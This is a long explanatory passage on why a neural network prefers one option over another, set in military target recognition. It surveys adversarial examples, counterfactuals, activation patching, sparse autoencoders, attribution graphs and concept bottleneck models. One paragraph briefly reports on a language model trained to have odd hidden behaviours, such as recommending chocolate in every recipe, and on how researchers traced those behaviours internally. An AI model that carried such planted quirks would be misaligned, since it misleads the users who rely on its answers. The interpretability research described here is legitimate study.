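In a photograph, the smallest change that reverses a choice may be invisible. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the margin rises or falls by 0.005 per unit of brightness at each pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the margin, about one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, would reduce it by 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.004 = 0.2. That would cancel A's lead without visibly changing the picture.

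An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network misclassifies it. In one well-known case, a network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Searching for an adversarial example can be the same as searching for a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their answers can differ.

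Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. A classifier that was always right would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since an image of a 3 can be changed until it really is a 9. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent but think they differ in what their features mean to people. For example, a loan applicant can make sense of a change in salary but not a change in 10,000 brightness values.

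Browne and Swift's distinction is easier to apply to a ranking of targets than Freiesleben's, which requires a correct answer. There may be no known correct answer to whether A should come before B, but an operator can at least tell whether a proposed change corresponds to anything recognisable. The invisible change really would make the network switch to B, but it doesn't identify any feature of the scene that the operator could check.

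### Keeping the changed picture realistic

One way to avoid invisible changes is to search only among realistic pictures, using a generative model, which learns to produce new pictures like those in its training data. Many such models turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Small changes to the code tend to produce another plausible picture instead of scattered specks.

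Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use this to answer "why A and not B?" for a foil chosen by the user. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a latent code, z₀, that reproduces the original picture, and keep any small remaining difference so that it can be added back.
2. Find the code z closest to z₀ for which the network considers A and B equally likely and every other class less likely.
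3. Show the difference between the two pictures.

When the researchers left out the condition on other classes, A and B became equally likely, but a third class often overtook both, so the picture explained the wrong contrast.

CDeepEx exposed a shortcut that the researchers had planted. They added a small grey square to the top left of every 8 in a set of handwritten digits. A network trained on these images recognised only 5% of 8s without the square, and labelled 77% of other digits as 8 when they had it. To explain why a digit was not an 8, CDeepEx drew the square, but LIME, Grad-CAM and a third method did not.

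A second test used a network that identified people's hair colour and sex with 95% accuracy. CDeepEx changed the eyes. The researchers then lightened the eyes in a picture of a dark-haired woman. The probability of "blonde" rose, as predicted, but in their graph it rose by only a few percentage points and stayed below 10%. Eye colour clearly influenced the network, though this test doesn't show that it was the main influence.

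A generative model might produce the same kind of 8 in every explanation, whichever network is being explained. To check this, Feghahati and colleagues used the same generative model to explain four versions of a digit network, which recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of 8s. The explanations looked more like real 8s as the network's accuracy rose. The researchers also warn that a sensible-looking counterfactual does not rule out other flaws, because the search returns only one change that works.

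Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed amount of noise to a picture and repeatedly adjusts the noisy version towards the foil. After each adjustment, a generative model produces a clean picture, which the classifier scores. The process stops when the foil's probability reaches 85%, or after 15 rounds. On faces and chest X-rays, it reversed at least 99.9% of the classifications. In the X-rays, it did so by removing pacemakers, which a medical network may use as a shortcut. It produced 1,000 counterfactuals of faces in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as the earlier method *MaskDiME* (2026).

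FiRe keeps its edits small by changing only the image regions with the largest gradients, which cover 5% to 20% of the pixels depending on the task, plus a narrow border around them. Its counterfactuals therefore depend on a kind of attribution. If the gradients are small at a feature the network relies on, FiRe may never edit that feature.

A realistic picture that reverses the answer can still be misleading. Bender and colleagues trained a copy of each network to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, and tested whether pictures that reversed the original's answer also reversed the copy's. For a network that recognised smiles, 91% of the reversals by an older diffusion method, DiME, also worked on the copy, as did 78% of those by a faster version. They then added a copyright-like tag to the training photographs so that it correlated with smiling. For the network trained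 on these photographs, the figures fell to 12% and 15%. The reversals that failed on the copy did change the original network's answer, but they seem to have exploited peculiarities of its weights instead of features it used more generally.

Their own method, SCE, searches on a smoothed imitation of the network, which has fewer such peculiarities, and then confirms the result on the original. All of its reversals carried over in the experiment with the tag. A simulated user with perfect knowledge then used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. Retraining cut the network's errors by 70% with SCE and by 3% with DiME, although a real user would probably notice less. However, SCE found a counterfactual for only 53% of the images of tissue samples, while DiME found one for 93%.

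A high reversal rate is thus a poor guide to quality by itself. Other measures may not be much better at predicting what people find helpful. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared standard measures with people's ratings on three datasets and found generally weak correlations that varied between datasets.

### A change to the input and a change in the world

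A counterfactual for the network describes what the network would do with a different input, not what would happen if someone made that change in the world. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the difference with car insurance. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so a network learns to predict a lower risk for minivans. Buying one would lower a driver's predicted risk without making the driver any safer.

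The ground around A has the same role. If the ground had been different, the network would have preferred B, even though A would still have been the same object. König and colleagues distinguish people who want to improve their outcome from auditors. They argue that people who want to improve their outcome should only get advice that would change the real risk, while auditors need to see what the network responds to. Someone investigating a targeting recommendation is an auditor, so the counterfactual about the ground is useful because it exposes a dependence that may be unjustified.

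The usual search also changes one input as if the others would stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 who is refused a loan. The bank's formula requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. A standard counterfactual would raise the salary to $100,000, but this is $15,000 more than necessary if people save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 would then also bring savings to $28,000, which is enough for the loan because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. In other cases the suggested change might not work at all. For example, moving a rice field uphill also makes it cooler, which could cancel the predicted gain in yield.

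A causal model of the inputs adds the missing equations. Return to the variant in which the ground and the outline work in combination, and suppose that outlines are harder to match on unfamiliar ground:

x4 = 0.5·x3 + u

The term u stands for everything else that affects the outline match. The calculation has three steps. First, the recorded values give u = 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45. Next, the engineer sets x3 to a new value. Finally, the equation gives the new x4, and the network runs on both. The margin becomes

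2·x3 + 2·(0.5·x3 + 0.45) − 2.8 = 3·x3 − 1.9

B now wins once the ground resemblance falls below about 0.633. With the outline match held at 0.8, it had to fall below 0.6.

Each threshold is correct for a different question. If an analyst suspects that a fault corrupted only the stored ground resemblance, the other inputs should stay fixed, and the threshold is 0.6. Wachter and colleagues defend their simpler method partly as a way to check data for such errors. If the analyst asks what would have happened had the object stood somewhere else, the outline match would have changed too, and the threshold is 0.633.

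Someone has to know the equation, but Wachter and colleagues point out that accurate causal models are difficult to build. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. König and colleagues need a further equation for the real outcome to find out whether a change would also alter it. For target recognition, that equation would have to describe what makes something the kind of object being sought, independently of the network's score.

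Nobody has a full set of such equations for the pixels of a photograph. Generative models can partly substitute for them, because they learn which features tend to occur together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lets a user switch named concepts on or off and adjusts the picture while respecting these correlations. But a correlation doesn't show which feature causes the other. If every training picture of a certain vehicle showed it on sand, a model used to add the vehicle might add sand as well. If the classifier then changed its answer, the picture would not show whether the vehicle or the sand was responsible.

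## Intervening on the network's internal layers

Attributions and counterfactuals treat everything between the inputs and the scores as a single step. For the invented network, they show that the ground resemblance put A ahead and that B would win below 0.6, but not what the network computed from the ground along the way. That gap is small with four named inputs but large with photographs. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that a heat map over an aircraft's wing does not show whether the network has learned the aircraft's geometry, its markings or something else that tends to appear there. An engineer who knew which of these the network used could better predict how it would handle a repainted aircraft.

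An engineer can test a claim about a network's internal layers by changing a value there, letting the rest of the calculation run as usual, and checking whether the scores change as predicted.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, define the effect of a set of internal values S as

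effect of S = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced)

M is the number that the engineer wants to explain. For the choice of A over B, it should be the score margin. To test h2 in the invented network, the engineer takes four steps:

1. Run the original scene and record h1 = 1.7, h2 = 0.4 and a margin of 0.2.
2. Run a second scene that differs only in its ground resemblance, which is 0.3. There h2 = max(0, 2·0.3 − 1) = 0.
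3. Run the original scene again, but replace h2 with 0 when the calculation reaches it.
4. Let the last layer compute the scores from h1 = 1.7 and the new h2. A scores 3.4 and B scores 3.6.

The margin falls from 0.2 to −0.2, so the program now recommends B, and the effect of h2 is 0.4. A third scene has much poorer pictures and gives h1 = 0.5. When the engineer puts that value into the original run, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.2. The margin is still 0.2, as it would be for any value of h1. If the engineer had used A's score as M instead of the margin, h1 would have had an effect of 2.4 and would have looked six times as important as h2.

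The result also depends on the replacement value, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. For example, replacing h2 with 0.3, its value for a scene with a ground resemblance of 0.65, leaves A ahead by 0.1. Researchers usually take the replacement from a run on a modified input, but some use zero or the unit's average activation. A unit in a real network may rarely be zero, so some of the change in the output may occur because the patched state is unusual.

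Patching in the opposite direction tests whether h2 = 0.4 is enough to restore A's lead. Copying that value from the original scene into the scene with a ground resemblance of 0.3 raises the margin there from −0.2 to 0.2. A's lead therefore needed that value of h2, and the value was also enough to restore it.

Path patching is a finer version that replaces a value on only one of the connections leaving a unit. Suppose h1 sends 0.5 to A but still sends 1.7 to B. Then A scores 1.4, B scores 3.6, and B wins by 2.2. h1 strongly affects both scores, but the effects cancel when they occur together. An engineer who patched only the connection to A could mistake h1 for the main reason that A won.

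Large networks have too many connections to test by hand. Barez and colleagues describe a program, ACDC, that works backwards from the output, patches each connection it reaches and discards those whose effect is below a set threshold. The remaining connections form a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates every effect from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It multiplies the slope at each connection by the difference between the two runs, so it has the same error as gradient times input. For the connection from the ground resemblance to h2, the estimate is 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8, twice the real effect.

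### Removing a concept from the contrast

Patching h2 works well because that unit carries only one kind of information. If information about a concept is spread over many units, an engineer can instead try to erase it from the whole layer. Jacovi and colleagues did this in civilian language models, using two operations on the final layer of activations.

The first operation keeps only the part of the layer that separates the fact from the foil. Let h be the list of activations, and let u be the fact's row of weights minus the foil's row. The projection is

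C(h) = u · (uᵀh) / (uᵀu)

where uᵀh means multiplying the matching entries of u and h and adding up the results. In the invented network, h = (1.7, 0.4) and u = (0, 1), so C(h) = (0, 0.4). The projection discards h1 and leaves the margin at 0.2.

The second operation removes a concept. The researchers train a simple linear classifier to detect the concept in h, erase the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeat this until no such classifier can detect the concept. They then measure how much the fact has lost relative to the foil:

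δ = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)]

Here p is a probability before the intervention and q is the same probability afterwards. Setting h2 to zero in the invented network lowers A's share from 0.55 to 0.45, so δ is 0.10. The drop of 0.433 for word overlap, when the model chose entailment rather than neutral, was also a δ.

As a check, the researchers trained a model on sentences containing planted words that revealed the answer, and their method correctly ranked those words as the most important. They then studied a model that reads short biographies and assigns each to one of 27 professions, with 87.5% accuracy. Removing information about gender had its largest effect on the choice of paralegal over attorney, with a δ of 0.804. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. The next largest effect was 0.225, for professor over teacher. For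 nurse over physician, it was only 0.084.

The researchers also masked names and pronouns in the text. This gave a δ of about 0.105 for paralegal rather than attorney and about 0.0002 for paralegal rather than composer. Both experiments suggest that the model used gender mainly to separate similar professions with different proportions of men. But 0.105 is far below 0.804. Masking may have left other signs of gender in the biographies. Erasing the gender direction may also have removed information about the professions, since gender and profession were closely related in these data.

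The method only erases information that a linear classifier can detect, and only in the last layer. A δ near zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored a concept, because the model may have used it in an earlier layer. This limit seems to have mattered for negation, where erasure gave inconclusive results. Two of the researchers then rewrote sentences by hand to add a negation without changing the meaning. The rewritten sentences showed that negation pushed the model toward contradiction over entailment (δ = 0.195) and, much more weakly, toward contradiction over neutral (δ = 0.051).

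### Testing what an internal value stands for

Patching can show that h2 mattered without showing what h2 represents. Causal abstraction tests a claim about both. The engineer writes a small causal model with named variables, maps each variable to an internal value in the network, and checks whether interventions on the model and on the network have matching results.

For the invented network, the claim might be that h2 represents whether the ground around A is familiar, meaning a resemblance above 0.6, and that the program recommends A if it is. The engineer can test this with interchange interventions, a technique developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that swaps internal values between inputs. Giving the original scene the second scene's unfamiliar ground changes the small causal model's recommendation to B. Copying h2 from the second scene does the same in the network. If the causal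 model and the network agree for every pair of scenes, the claim correctly explains the recommendation.

Suppose a colleague thinks h2 represents the outline match. The second scene has the same outline match as the original, 0.8, so if the colleague is right, copying its h2 should leave A in front. The network switches to B instead, so the claim fails. But if the ground and the outline had agreed in every scene, both claims would have passed. Interchange interventions therefore need unusual cases where the two disagree, which ordinary accuracy tests tend to lack.

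Causal scrubbing, a related test, swaps only values that should be interchangeable if the claim is true, and checks whether the output stays the same. Copying h2 from a scene with a ground resemblance of 0.9 keeps A in first place, which is consistent with the claim, but raises its lead from 0.2 to 0.6. The claim about familiar ground therefore explains why the network chose A, but not the size of A's lead.

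In a large network, the engineer must also find out where a variable is stored. No single unit may correspond to it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a much longer list. The hope is that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing, even when the original units are polysemantic. Sharma applied one to a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft, mostly civilian, in photographs with 92.2% accuracy. The network's final stage divides each picture into 49 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 feature activations, z, and then tries to recover the original numbers:

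z = max(0, W·x + b)

x̂ = V·z + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

average of (x̂ − x)² + 0.01 × average of |z|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features towards zero. Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.78% of the variation in the activations of the test pictures.

The features come without names, so Sharma looked at the 50 patches that activated each of the leading features most strongly and chose eight features with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. These names are approximate, since one feature responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and all 50 of its patches came from Boeing 737s.

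Sharma then intervened on both the pictures and the features. The table gives averages for the eight features, with the margin measured between the correct family and its closest rival:

| Intervention | Fall in margin | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch and its neighbours | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same picture | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature in all 49 patches | 0.113 | 0% |
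| Suppress a random feature in all 49 patches | 0.001 | 0% |

Suppressing the landing-gear feature directly had only a small effect, so most of what the network used in the blurred area must have reached the scores through other features. Someone who saw only the labels and the blurring results might wrongly conclude that the network recognises a 737 by its landing gear. Sharma chose the eight features by hand and suppressed them one at a time. Suppressing related features together might have changed some answers, and would be a fairer test of whether the landing gear as a whole mattered.

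### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes one layer. To follow a calculation through many layers, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, build attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate what part of the network does to its input, using features that are mostly zero.
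2. Put the transcoder in place of that part, which produces a "replacement model".
3. For the text under study, add corrections so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's. Hold attention fixed at its original values. (Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between words.)
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output.
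5. Discard the features and connections with little influence, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

The strength of the connection from a feature s to a later value t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the feature's activation and w(s→t) is the slope of t with respect to it. This is gradient times input again, applied between internal values.

Every such graph explains a single number. In most studies that number is the score of the model's next word, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a score for the presence of a concept instead. An engineer could also use a score margin, and h1 would then drop out of a graph of the invented network.

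Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its attribution graph, a group of features that the researchers labelled "Texas" lay between those for Dallas and those for Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an intermediate representation of the state helped produce "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

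An operator would want a similar explanation of why the network ranked A above B, but the Austin example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the texts they tried. Even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A feature with a small contribution can still decide a close choice, as h2 does in the invented network. The same researchers studied a model that had learned odd behaviors, including recommending chocolate in recipes whether or not it suited the dish. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features that the researchers associated with these behaviors contributed only weakly, and less than the features for ordinary cooking. But when the researchers pushed the weaker features below zero, the answer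 changed to "vegetables".

### Where the reconstruction is incomplete

The replacement model is only an approximation. For a small 18-layer language model, the best version that Ameisen and colleagues built predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of a varied set of test cases that excluded the easiest ones. The corrections in step 3 make it match the original for one particular text, but they appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also traces the information that moved from one word to another without explaining why the model moved it.

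Two models can also produce the same output through different internal steps, so the researchers check each graph by changing features in the original model. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. Part of that agreement was guaranteed, because the experiments hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces the direct effects before that layer to match. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch to Sacramento.

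Backup routes are a problem for all of these methods, including plain patching. In the variant where either the ground or the outline is enough to put A first, suppose a separate hidden unit responds to each. Replacing the ground unit's value with zero changes nothing, and replacing the outline unit's value only reduces A's lead from 0.4 to 0.2. B wins only if the engineer replaces both.

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every text they examined. When the model named the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" ran through features for Jordan, while another began with the word "sport" and promoted sports in general. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Whatever decided a close choice could easily lie in the unexplained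 part. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain a whole task by averaging effects over many inputs. An operator would need to find the circuit behind one particular answer, and research on how to do that is more recent.

### Criticisms from 2026

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies an error that affects a common type of autoencoder. These autoencoders give every feature a score, keep the k highest and set the others to zero. Suppose that k is 2 and that three features score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. If an intervention raises the last score by 0.02, that feature jumps from zero to 0.51, and the one that scored 0.50 drops to zero. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts no change in either. (The "margin" in Li's title is a feature's distance from this cut-off, not a difference between two options'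 scores.)

Li tested five public pairs of autoencoders, each covering two successive layers of a small language model. Switching off a single feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair, the standard graph's predictions of the new feature values had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Repeating the selection after adding the predicted changes cut this to 0.121. However, the corrected values were worse at predicting the model's output in a test of subject-verb agreement. Rerunning the model was also faster than the correction for the numbers of interventions Li timed. An engineer with a few specific questions may therefore do better to patch the network and rerun it than to rely on a graph's predictions.

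A more basic objection is that some features may come from the transcoder rather than the network under study. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for language models. In the later layers, around half or more of feature activity typically came from features that closely matched a single unit in the original network. Those features tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the others varied much more. In one comparison, the largest transcoder had about a million features, but only about 22,000 of them had a close match in a second training run.

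Many of the remaining features were still meaningful, responding to specific two-word phrases that no single unit picked out. But the original units, after a small adjustment, predicted the model's output better than the transcoders did, so some of what a transcoder learns apparently has little to do with the model's behaviour. A convincing label on a feature is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that individual units may be a better starting point than most researchers have assumed.

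Some researchers have become less ambitious about fully reconstructing networks. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a member of a Google DeepMind team said the team had turned to more practical work, which it could judge by results on testable tasks.

### Labels, labour and target recognition

People supply much of the meaning in a finished graph. Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels "very rough interpretations", and one feature in their Texas group actually responds to law and government in Texas. They chose the labels and groups before they saw the results of their interventions, so they at least could not adjust the names to fit. Their pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

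Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a good graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking it can take longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating the grouping to save some of this labour. A language model can write a rationale in seconds, but that text is another output and may not describe the internal steps.

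Nearly all the evidence on attribution graphs comes from language models, though some researchers have begun to adapt the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts images and text, and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders for FLUX.1, a model that generates images. Sharma's study of aircraft photographs is closer to target recognition, but it covers one network and eight features.

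No public study appears to apply activation patching, sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs to recognising or ranking military targets, though armed forces or their contractors may have done so without publishing it. Patching would be the easiest of the three to try, since it needs only the network's weights and suitable pairs of inputs. For instance, an engineer could run the network on two radar images of the same vehicle on different ground, copy activations from one run to the other, layer by layer, and find where the ground begins to affect the margin. Attribution graphs would also need a transcoder, and probably a new one whenever the developers retrained the network.

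The time needed to trace each decision would be a serious obstacle during operations. Tracing recommendations for 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day of the war in Iran, would take experts 1,000 to 2,000 hours, before any checking, even if each trace took no longer than one of Anthropic's successful examples. At the success rate Lindsey and colleagues reported, about 750 of those traces would not produce a satisfying explanation. These methods are more practical for investigating one disputed recommendation, where an engineer can spend days on a single pair of options and test each suspected cause by intervening on the network.

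## Systems that supply their own reasons

An officer with a few minutes to approve a recommendation can't wait for an expert to trace it through the network's layers. Some developers therefore try to make the system supply a reason along with its choice. They may build a network with named intermediate steps that a person can read, or have a language model write the reason in ordinary sentences.

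### Named concepts between the picture and the score

A concept bottleneck model first uses an image network to score a picture on a list of concepts that people chose in advance. A much simpler second stage, often a weighted sum, then computes the answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and to grade osteoarthritis in X-rays.

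The user can read the concept scores and the weights, and comparing two options takes only a subtraction. Suppose that an invented bottleneck model scores three concepts for each option and applies the same weights to both:

| Concept | Weight | Option A | Option B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Familiar ground | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Matching outline | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
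| Total score | | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Each concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its scores for A and B. The clear pictures contribute nothing because A and B share them, and the outline accounts for nine-tenths of the score margin. Unlike integrated gradients, this calculation needs no baseline because it compares A directly with B. If the options are instead two labels for one picture, each label has its own weights, and a concept's contribution is its score multiplied by the difference in weights.

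The user can also overrule a concept score. If an analyst decides from the picture that A's outline match deserves only 0.4, A's total falls to 3.7 and B comes first. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model processes it. Such corrections also test the second stage, since its answers should improve as people supply more of the true concepts.

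Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence contractor Raytheon wanted explanations of this general kind for software that recognises aircraft in satellite pictures. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, they argue that an analyst with no training in AI can reason about concepts more easily than about highlighted pixels. But they point out that some methods require people to label examples of every concept by hand, while methods that discover concepts automatically may find ones that people can't interpret. A standard concept bottleneck also requires this labelling, and it leaves part of the choice unexplained because an ordinary neural network still produces the 0.8 score for A's outline.

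### When a concept score contains something else

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that its label does not name. Suppose A and B both have matching outlines, but A stands on familiar ground and B does not. The first stage gives A an outline score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.7. A test that counts any score above 0.5 as "matching" would mark both as correct. But the outline score has a weight of 3, so the 0.2 difference adds 0.6 to A's lead. The display attributes this 0.6 to the outline, although it came from the ground.

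Training can produce this result because developers often train both stages together. Anything in the concept scores that helps the second stage reach the right answer then reduces the error, whether or not it fits the concept's name. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the effect with artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A model with graded scores was still highly accurate, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the researchers made every score a yes or no. Yes-or-no scores may not fully prevent leakage, since Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues suspect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that it can occur whatever form the scores take.

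Researchers can measure leakage by comparing a predicted concept with its true label:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(cᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ*; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the model's score for the concept, cᵢ* is the true label and y is the right answer. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and about 0.1 for two designs with richer concept scores. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which means its concept scores don't explain its answers.

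*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct check for leakage. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the labels carried no information about their pictures, and retrained the model. Any accuracy above guessing then had to come from leakage. Their own design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one that finds concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

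The largest recent comparison suggests that leakage can account for most of a model's accuracy. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested six bottleneck models on three sets of civilian pictures, next to an ordinary network:

| Pictures | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects and their parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
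| Objects and their parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet labels only 40 parts to distinguish 158 classes. A model given the true part labels was right about 12% of the time. The models with graded scores beat this by 59 to 63 percentage points, so most of their accuracy must have come from something other than the presence or absence of the named parts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus over what the true concepts allow. The models predicted 98% to 99% of the parts correctly, so a user who read the scores would have had no warning of the leakage.

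Even an accurate concept score may come from the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues tested models on artificial pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which was worse than chance. They had probably memorised which attributes go with which species. If so, the network recognised the species first and then filled in the beak and wings that such a bird usually has, which is the reverse of the order the display suggested.

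### Prototypes and visible steps

A prototype network explains by comparison with its training pictures. The best-known design comes from Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, who described it in *This Looks Like That* in 2019. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes for each class, and each one corresponds to a small patch of a real training picture. For a new picture, the network goes through these steps:

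1. Convert every region of the picture into a list of activations.
2. For each prototype, find the region with the smallest distance d from it.
3. Turn that distance into a similarity, log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Multiply the similarities by weights and add them up to get each class's score.

The user sees each matching region of the new picture beside the training patch it resembles. The contrast is again a subtraction, with each prototype contributing its similarity multiplied by the difference between its weights for A and B. An operator could read that A won because one region resembled a patch from A's training pictures more closely than any region resembled B's patches. If the deciding patch showed mostly ground, the operator might notice the shortcut.

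A pair of patches doesn't show whether the network matched them by colour, shape or texture. The network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's judgement. *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, published by Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues in 2021, showed that slight noise or ordinary JPEG compression was enough to change which regions a network treated as similar.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, built a network that shows its sequence of steps. It answers questions about pictures by passing them through a chain of small modules. The laboratory's *Transparency by Design Network* gives the example of a search for large metal cylinders, in which one module finds the large items, another the metallic ones and a third the cylinders. Each module highlights its findings on the picture, so an analyst can see which items it classed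 as large or metallic.

An analyst could contrast the two options by finding the step that treated them differently. If the first two modules highlighted both A and B but the cylinder module highlighted only A, the network chose A because it classified A, but not B, as a cylinder. This explanation is clear and would expose many errors, such as a module that highlighted a shadow. It doesn't explain how the cylinder module distinguished A from B, because each module is itself a neural network. The laboratory's test set of 70,000 images and 700,000 questions also used computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. Questions about such scenes divide easily into steps, but a ranking of military options may not.

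### Rules around a learned component

Developers can also leave the network as it is and surround it with written rules. Suppose that the first invented network scores A at 3.8 and B at 3.6, and a rule subtracts 1 from any option whose latest picture is more than an hour old. If this applies only to A, the final margin is

A − B = 0.2 − (1 − 0) = −0.8

The program recommends B, and the user can read that A broke the one-hour rule and would otherwise have led by 0.2. If both pictures are old, the penalties cancel and A wins by 0.2. The rules don't explain this result, because the remaining difference comes entirely from the network.

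*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) shows how a program that schedules nurses can automatically explain a choice by contrasting it with an alternative. The program gives a schedule 3 penalty points if a nurse's two days off are separate instead of consecutive, and 5 points plus the number of missing nurses if a shift is understaffed. When a user asks why it made a certain assignment, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and looks for penalties in that alternative. It might answer that the night shift would have had one nurse instead of the required three, a penalty of 7 points.

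Like MYCIN, the nurse scheduler can explain its choices because the rules it cites are the ones it ran. It contains no neural network. A rule in a targeting system might depend on a network to determine whether its conditions are met, such as whether a picture shows a certain kind of vehicle, and an error there would carry over into the explanation. Stramandinoli and colleagues discuss more ambitious combinations, in which a network draws on a large graph of facts about the world, but a human expert still has to select the facts relevant to each explanation.

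### DARPA's programme

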